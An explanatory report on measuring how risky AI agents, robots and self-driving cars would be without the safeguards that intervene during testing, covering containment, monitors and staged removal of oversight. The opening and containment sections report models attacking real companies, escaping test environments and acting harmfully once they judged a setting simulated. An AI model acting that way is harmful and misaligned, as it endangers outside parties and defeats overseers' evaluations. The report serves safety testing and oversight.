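The first review found six runs in which models attacked real companies, or about one in 23,500. That rate includes many runs where the model had no reason to look beyond its target, so it doesn't show how often a model attacks when it does have a reason. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 situation as a simulation, with an exercise that had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. They took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, and this evaluation awareness makes even the 30% figure hard to apply to real systems.

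### Relaxing the inner safeguards while the outer ones hold

Anthropic needs to run some tests without safeguards to learn what the model can do if someone gets past them. Without such tests, it might also never have seen the recklessness it now trains its models to avoid. In its July post, Anthropic wrote that testing without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

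In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) describes a way to do this called nested containment. The model works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where testers can relax selected safeguards to see behaviour that those safeguards would otherwise suppress. The sandbox sits within an outer boundary that the model can't change and whose protections stay on throughout. In the first formula's terms, the testers set coverage to zero for harms inside the sandbox and keep it as close as possible to 100% for harms to anyone outside.

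The outer protections can be simple. A network can block all traffic to the internet without detecting whether a request is part of an attack or using any information about the exercise. Checking one narrow condition is often much easier than solving the model's task, so ordinary software can sometimes contain a very capable model.

Lu adds four measures, most of which would have helped in Anthropic's tests. The first is to check independently that each protection works, rather than rely on what the testers or their partners believe. Trying to reach an outside website from the test machines could have revealed the open connection before the first run. The second is monitoring that the model can't see or influence, which would have alerted someone during a run. The third is to have several supervisors, human or AI, judge proposed actions from different angles, for example by asking what publishing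 a package would do to other people. The fourth is a coordinated shutdown, which stops the model and everything it has started. It can't undo harm outside the test, so stopping Mythos 5 after it had published the package would not have removed the package from the systems that had installed it.

Two barriers are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. If each is open by mistake in one run in 1,000, and the mistakes are unrelated, both are open in one run in a million. But if the same team sets up both on the same wrong assumption about internet access, both may be open in one run in 1,000. The model may also break through the barriers, as OpenAI's models did in July when they escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Models that are better at hacking are harder to contain, and testers have to choose the barriers before the test shows how good the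 model is.

A closed boundary also makes some tests less realistic, because no isolated network behaves exactly like the internet and a model may notice the difference. In a separate test, again without safeguards, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions against real targets, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of when the realism of internet access is worth the risk. In October 2026, American agencies published voluntary guidance on securing test environments, according to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

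Nested containment can recover some of the lost information. Lu suggests that if a model gets out of the sandbox but is still inside the outer boundary, testers may let it continue for a while to see whether it looks for another way out or enlists other agents. They would stop it when it could affect anyone outside. They can then count attempts to leave separately from successful escapes, as with forbidden payments in a simulated bank.

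## Which correction fits which case

Most of the safeguards in these cases made a system look safer in testing than it was without them. Hacking tests run with the safeguards switched off make a system look more dangerous than it is with them on. The table's fourth column gives the error someone would make by treating the test result as a forecast of harm in use.

| Case | Safeguard | What happened to it | Error in the forecast | Correction | Weakest assumption |
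|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber in Tempe | Safety driver | Stopped watching the road | Too low | None before the crash | The driver is always watching |
| Waymo in Phoenix | Safety driver | Waymo removed the driver | Too low by a factor of about 2.4 | Counterfactual replay | The simulator predicts how other people would react |
| Tesla's robotaxis | Safety monitor | Tesla removed the monitor and kept remote staff | Unclear | Comparing crash rates before and after | Software, streets and mileage figures are comparable |
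| Robots in simulated kitchens | AI supervisor | Researchers switched it off | Too low | The same scenes with and without it | Chance explains little of the difference |
| Robots trained behind a filter | Safety filter | Researchers switched it off | Too low | Testing without it in simulation | The simulation matches the real robot |
| Agents with tools | A block, or the lack of tools | Developers remove the block or add tools | Too low | Counting attempts as well as effects | The model treats simulated tools like real ones |
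| Coding agents | Approval by the user | Users approve out of habit or turn prompts off | Too low | Planting dangerous commands | Paid testers behave like developers at work |
| Yue's email agent | Instruction to ask first | Apparently lost in compaction | Too low | Testing at full length, past several compactions | The test contains the temptations of real use |
| GPT-5 series | The model's awareness of being tested | Absent in real use | Usually too low | Deployment simulation | People ask the new model for the same things |
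| Hacking tests | Filters and account monitoring | Off in the test, on in public use | Too high | Testing the safeguards separately | Attackers do no better than the testers |

Testers should repeat a run without the safeguard when they can do so without endangering anyone, as they can in a simulated kitchen or bank. They mostly can't on public roads or in services with real users, so they have to use records containing many interventions to estimate what would have happened without them.

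### Reporting a range

Every intervention either prevented a harm or didn't. The simplest correction is to count all of them as prevented harms, then none of them, and report both results. In the notation of the second formula, the unassisted risk h lies between

r − f and r − f + i.

If an agent causes harm in three of 1,000 runs and a reviewer stops it in 40 others, the risk without the reviewer is between 0.3% and 4.3%, assuming the reviewer causes no harm. A developer who can accept a 5% risk needs no further analysis, but one who can accept only 1% has to examine the 40 interventions. If 35 of them were clearly unnecessary, the upper limit falls to 0.8%.

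The range is narrow when a safeguard rarely steps in without good reason. In Uchibeke's payment experiment, counting every blocked transfer as a prevented harm gave a rate of 21 per 10,000 runs, and the rate without the check was 18. For Waymo in 2019, the same method would give a range from about 3 to more than 4,700 contacts per million miles, because operators took over so often for harmless reasons. Replay gave an estimate of 7.7.

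Testers trying to narrow the range have to decide which system they are judging. *DRARL* (2025) describes a way to improve driving software using takeovers on Chinese roads. It separates takeovers caused by the driving policy from those with other causes, such as obstacles on the road. That makes sense for retraining the policy, but someone estimating how often the whole car would crash can't discard a takeover just because another part of the car was at fault.

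Even the upper limit depends on assumptions. It assumes each intervention prevents at most one harm, although a car that a driver stops might otherwise have hit two people. It also leaves out anything that would have gone wrong later in a run the supervisor cut short.

### Giving more weight to uninterrupted runs

When patients leave a medical study early, researchers can correct for their absence by giving more weight to the patients who stayed and resemble those who left. Testers can likewise treat an intervention as the end of an observation and give more weight to the uninterrupted runs that resemble the interrupted ones.

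The weight is one divided by the share of similar runs that finished without an intervention. Here is an invented example with 1,000 drives:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Drives started | 800 | 200 |
| Drives that the operator interrupted | 80 | 150 |
| Drives that finished | 720 | 50 |
| Finished drives with a collision | 9 | 5 |
| Weight of each finished drive | 1.11 | 4 |
| Estimated collisions without an operator | 10 | 20 |

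Of the 770 finished drives, 1.8% had a collision. That figure is too low because operators interrupted most of the night drives, which were more dangerous. Weighting corrects for this and gives 30 collisions in 1,000 drives, or 3%.

This weighting works only if, among the night drives, the interrupted ones were no more dangerous than the others. But a competent operator will interrupt the drives that are about to go wrong. If 60 of the 150 interrupted night drives would have ended in a collision, instead of the 15 that the method assumes, the true rate is 7.5%. With a perfect operator, no finished drive has a collision, so the estimate is zero under any weighting, however bad the car is.

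Statisticians know the problem well. *On Flexible Inverse Probability of Treatment and Intensity Weighting* (2024) notes that dropout can bias results when it is related to the outcome. Sorting drives into finer groups, for example by rain and traffic, helps a little, but operators react to things nobody records, such as a cyclist's glance over the shoulder.

Very large weights are a warning that the result may depend on very few cases. If only one of 200 night drives finished, that drive would represent all 200 and could decide the result. *Evaluation of adaptive treatment strategies in an observational study* (2018) found more large weights when comparing more complicated combinations of treatment and monitoring, and took them as a sign that the data contained almost no patients for some comparisons. In a safety test, very large weights would mean that supervisors almost never let the system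 handle certain situations by itself.

Weighting is best for interruptions unrelated to danger, such as the end of a shift or a scheduled stop to cool a robot's motors. Testers can weight for these routine interruptions and replay any interruptions where someone saw a hazard.

### What "without intervention" means

In drug trials, the equivalent of the safety driver is rescue medication, which doctors give to patients whose assigned treatment isn't working. Drury (2025), in *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference*, uses the example of PIONEER 1, a trial that compared semaglutide tablets with a placebo in people with type 2 diabetes. Patients whose blood sugar stayed too high could take rescue medication, and more of those on the placebo needed it. This probably lowered the placebo group's blood sugar and made the drug's advantage look smaller.

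The International Council for Harmonisation's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) requires researchers to decide in advance how their question treats events such as a patient taking rescue medication. The American regulator, the FDA, adopted it in *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). The addendum describes several options. Under a "treatment policy" strategy, researchers use each patient's result whether or not the patient took rescue medication. Under a "hypothetical" strategy, they estimate what the result would have been in a different situation, such as one where rescue medication was not available. Under a "composite" strategy, they can count needing rescue medication as a failure.

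The robot that Shen and colleagues tested in 200 kitchen scenes shows how much the choice matters:

| Question | Strategy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the robot succeed with a supervisor available? | Treatment policy | 70.5% |
| How often would it succeed if no supervisor were available? | Hypothetical | 57.5% |
| How often does it succeed without needing the supervisor? | Composite | 51% |
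| How often does it succeed in scenes where the supervisor didn't step in? | None of these | 98% |

The robot's success rate "without intervention" could mean any of the last three figures. ICH cautions against similar wording in trials, because "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medication is unavailable or that the patient doesn't need it. The 98% is the most misleading figure, because the supervisor selected those scenes by leaving the robot alone when it was doing well.

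Anyone making a precise safety claim therefore has to state whether the safeguard is present. One claim about Waymo's cars in 2019 is that they had 3.3 contacts per million miles with operators able to take over. Another is that they would have had 7.7 with no operators available. Both can be true, but only the second applies to a driverless taxi.

Medical statisticians disagree about hypothetical strategies. Fleming (2025) regrets that so many trials have proposed these and some other strategies for their main results. Mitroiu (2020) found that guidelines mostly advised the treatment policy strategy, while drug companies mostly used the hypothetical one, largely because they hadn't collected the data that the treatment policy strategy needs. One objection to hypothetical strategies is that patients in ordinary care can usually get another drug, so their doctors may not be interested in what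 would happen without rescue medication.

That objection is weaker when the developer plans to remove the safeguard, because the hypothetical situation will soon be real. The outcome without the safeguard is still hard to estimate, though, and ICH advises researchers to agree that a reliable estimate is possible before they commit to a question. If the safeguard will stay, the treatment policy figure is the right one. ICH suggests accompanying such a figure with the number of patients who used additional medication, and a developer could report the intervention rate in the same way.

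### Removing a safeguard in stages

A developer can also let the system run without the safeguard for a short time, and for longer if nothing goes wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) works out how much further operation a clean record can justify.

They start from the developer's confidence before operation begins, P, that the system has no faults that could cause a mishap. A mishap can be any event the developer chooses, such as an injury. If there is a fault, Bishop and colleagues assume that its failure rate is as misleading as possible, low enough to have stayed hidden so far but high enough to cause trouble soon. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have got through all past operation without a mishap. The chance that it gets through k times as much future operation is then at least

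[P + (1 − P) · x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P) · x],

where x takes the value between 0 and 1 that makes the result smallest. The table applies their results to a system with 100,000 clean miles.

| Confidence before operation | Further miles with 95% confidence of no mishap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20,000 |
| 75% | 60,000 |
| 82% | 100,000 |
| 90% | 300,000 |
| 93% | 1,000,000 |

If the next 300,000 miles are clean too, the developer with 90% confidence has 400,000 clean miles and can plan for another 1.2 million. The chance of a mishap over all the stages together is at most 10%, which was the developer's original doubt.

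Bishop and colleagues treat a very low failure rate as almost equivalent to having no faults for a short early period, because they don't expect anyone to believe that a self-driving car on public roads is fault-free. In their example, a developer is 80% confident that its cars would have at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence of having none during testing. Accident-free driving then justifies three times as much further driving. The developer can run one car for a month, three cars the next month and nine the month after. Those 13 car-months justify another 39, or a little over four months with nine cars. The approximation holds for about the first 100 car-months, if each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month.

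A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. With k = 3, a year of clean operation justifies three more years for a fleet of constant size but only one more year for a fleet that has grown steadily from zero. In another example, five vehicles run for two years before a factory starts adding ten a month. The period with 95% confidence then drops to 10 months. If the factory instead starts with three a month and reaches ten a month after a year, the period never falls below about 15 months.

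This result depends on several conditions:

- Neither the system nor the way people use it changes. If developers can show that updates never make the system less safe, the old record still counts.
- Past operation is a fair sample of future operation. A test limited to summer reveals little about winter.
- There have been no mishaps. A single one removes all the confidence that the method provides, and Bishop and colleagues had not yet extended it to cover that case.
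- The developer's original confidence has a sound basis.

The first condition is a problem when a safeguard is removed, because removing the driver is itself a change. Developers can use supervised miles if they count every takeover that would have ended in a mishap as a mishap. Otherwise, the supervised record can only help to justify P, and the count of clean miles restarts at zero.

Waymo's replays allow the first approach. They showed no event in the two highest severity classes in 6.1 million miles. The same study included 65,000 driverless miles, about 1% of that distance. If the replays were accurate and the cars and roads comparable, prior confidence of less than 7% would have been enough for 95% confidence that the driverless miles would include no such event. Tesla went from 380,000 driverless miles to a million in about six weeks. Even with a clean record, that increase would have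 required prior confidence of more than 82%. Tesla had already reported several minor crashes, so it could have used the method only for more serious events.

### Running a safeguard silently

Before removing a safeguard, a developer can set it to record what it would have stopped without stopping it. Cartagena and Teixeira's tests of language-model agents included such a condition, with silent logging. If the harms can safely be allowed to happen, as in a simulation, the developer can measure almost everything in the two formulas with one silent run.

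For example, an agent might cause harm in 60 of 10,000 runs with simulated tools, while a silent block flags 200 runs, including 54 of the 60 harmful ones. The unassisted risk is then 0.6%, and the block's coverage is 90%. Of the block's 200 interventions, 27% would have prevented a harm, and the other 146 would have stopped runs needlessly.

A silent log doesn't show what would have happened after an intervention. An agent might have found another way to do the same harm, and a supervisor's help might have failed. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem with their paired runs. The pairing also lets them report a retention rate, the share of the robot's solo successes that remain successes with the supervisor, which was 90%.

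If a silent run could cause real harm, another safeguard has to stay active during it. A company that wants to replace human approval with a classifier can let people keep deciding while the classifier records its verdicts. The company may then mistake the commands people refuse for a complete list of the dangerous ones.

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 planted commands, the classifier blocked 96% of the dangerous commands that testers refused but only 89% of all the dangerous ones, because it tended to miss the same ones that testers missed. A company relying on the 96% would mistakenly expect 4% of dangerous commands to get through at deployment. The true figure was 11%, about 2.6 times as many. Anthropic could calculate this because it knew how many dangerous commands it had planted.

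### Safety cases that list their safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers of self-driving vehicles can follow UL 4600, an American standard for writing and maintaining one. According to Bishop and colleagues, developers following this standard update the safety case with feedback from actual operation. The standard also uses safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds.

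Such a document could name every safeguard that the argument relies on, give the coverage it assumes and include a regular check that the safeguard is still there. The cases suggest what to check:

- For a safety driver, a camera can measure how long the driver looks away from the road. In Tempe it would have been 34% of the time.
- For an approval prompt, the company can plant imitation commands from time to time, as in Anthropic's study.
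- For an instruction to an agent, the harness can check after each compaction that the text is still in the model's context.
- For a rule that two people must approve a change, software can look for accounts that are able to make the change alone.
- For an isolated network, a test machine can try to reach an outside website before every run.

Each check also needs a limit that triggers a planned response. If a safety case assumes that users refuse 80% of dangerous commands but they refuse only 14%, the developer could restrict what the agent may do until a better safeguard is in place. A check provides little protection if nobody has to act on it, as with the driver-facing cameras that Uber already had in every car.

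### What current rules require

California's April 2026 rules require companies to remove the driver in steps. They must test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to offer a commercial service. According to the California DMV, ordinary cars must drive at least 50,000 miles in each testing phase, and heavy vehicles 500,000. If safety requires it, the agency can also limit the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles drive.

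Going driverless also involves requirements beyond mileage. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), seven kinds of change require a modified permit, including a different level of automation and different days of operation. A modification triggers further requirements for mileage, documents and the safety case. Before approving commercial deployment, the DMV has to find that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define.

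The safety case has to cover at least 14 areas. In the draft that the California DMV (2026) published in January, one of them is remote operation, the safeguard that replaces the driver. Companies that test without a driver would have to describe when a car requests remote help, how quickly staff respond, and the average and longest delays on the communication link. None of the 14 areas specifically requires an estimate of how many crashes the driver had prevented, although a company could include one under validation testing.

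The mileage minimum also doesn't limit how fast a fleet may grow afterwards. Using Bishop and colleagues' method, a developer with 90% prior confidence and 50,000 clean driverless miles could justify 150,000 more. A thousand taxis would cover that distance in one day if each drove 150 miles.

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, though these requirements don't apply yet. Providers will have to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. They will need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

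Removing human oversight from a high-risk system would normally count, because oversight is one of the requirements. If a company that only uses the system makes the change, it can take on the provider's duties. But self-driving cars mainly come under separate EU vehicle law, and most coding and email agents probably aren't high-risk.

Both sets of rules work better for safeguards that someone removes on purpose than for those that weaken or disappear unnoticed. California requires test drivers to monitor the road, and the AI Act will require organisations to assign competent people to oversight. But neither a driver who gradually stops paying attention nor a summary that drops a user's instruction triggers a new permit or assessment. The California DMV does expect companies to refine their safety cases throughout a system's life, which gives them a place to record regular checks on their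 safeguards.

### Rare catastrophic harms

None of these methods works well for a disaster that might happen once in millions of uses. If testing had thousands of interventions and no disasters, the range of possible disaster rates runs from zero to a figure too high to be useful, and weighting gives an estimate of zero. Replay and deployment simulation can miss an event that needs an unusual combination of circumstances. Staged removal limits how many people are exposed at first, but the first sign of a fault may be the disaster itself.

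Larger tests soon become impractical. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation that a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its self-driving cars kill no more people per mile than average American drivers. Someone already 90% sure that the cars were 100 times safer than required would still need 69 million. Waymo's driverless cars reached 271 million miles only in 2026, after years of software updates.

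For language models, Kaur calculates that if a harm occurs in fewer than about one in 70,000 prompts, a test of 100,000 prompts that finds no harm would not double the odds that a model has half that rate rather than the full rate. Kaur advises relying on other evidence for such harms instead of asking for larger tests. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) reports a similar conclusion from civil aviation in the 1990s, when engineers could not afford enough test flights to demonstrate the required safety.

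The other evidence may be wrong too. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which 90% of new airliner models have at most one accident in ten million flights, while the other 10% have one in every hundred. A passenger who doesn't know which kind a new model is faces a risk of about one in 1,000 per flight, almost all of it from the bad models. A developer who is 90% sure that an agent is extremely safe is in the same position. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly an assessment can fail.

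Worst-case testing inside a secure boundary is the best available method because testers try to cause the harm, or a safe imitation of it, instead of waiting for it to occur by chance. Kaur shows how informative a good attempt can be. If a team's method would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and appear to succeed against only 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. Ordinary testing would need about 4,400 prompts without harm to shift the odds as far, even if the harm were as common as one in 1,000.

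The team has to try its method on a model known to be dangerous before it can know the 90% figure. The figure may also be too high if the new model recognises the test and hides what it can do. A failed campaign is evidence only about harms that someone thought of trying to cause.

If the attempt succeeds, the developer knows that the system can cause the disaster but not how often it would do so. None of the other methods can then show that the safeguard is safe to remove. The developer should keep it, add others that fail for different reasons, and plant imitation attacks to measure what share the safeguards stop.
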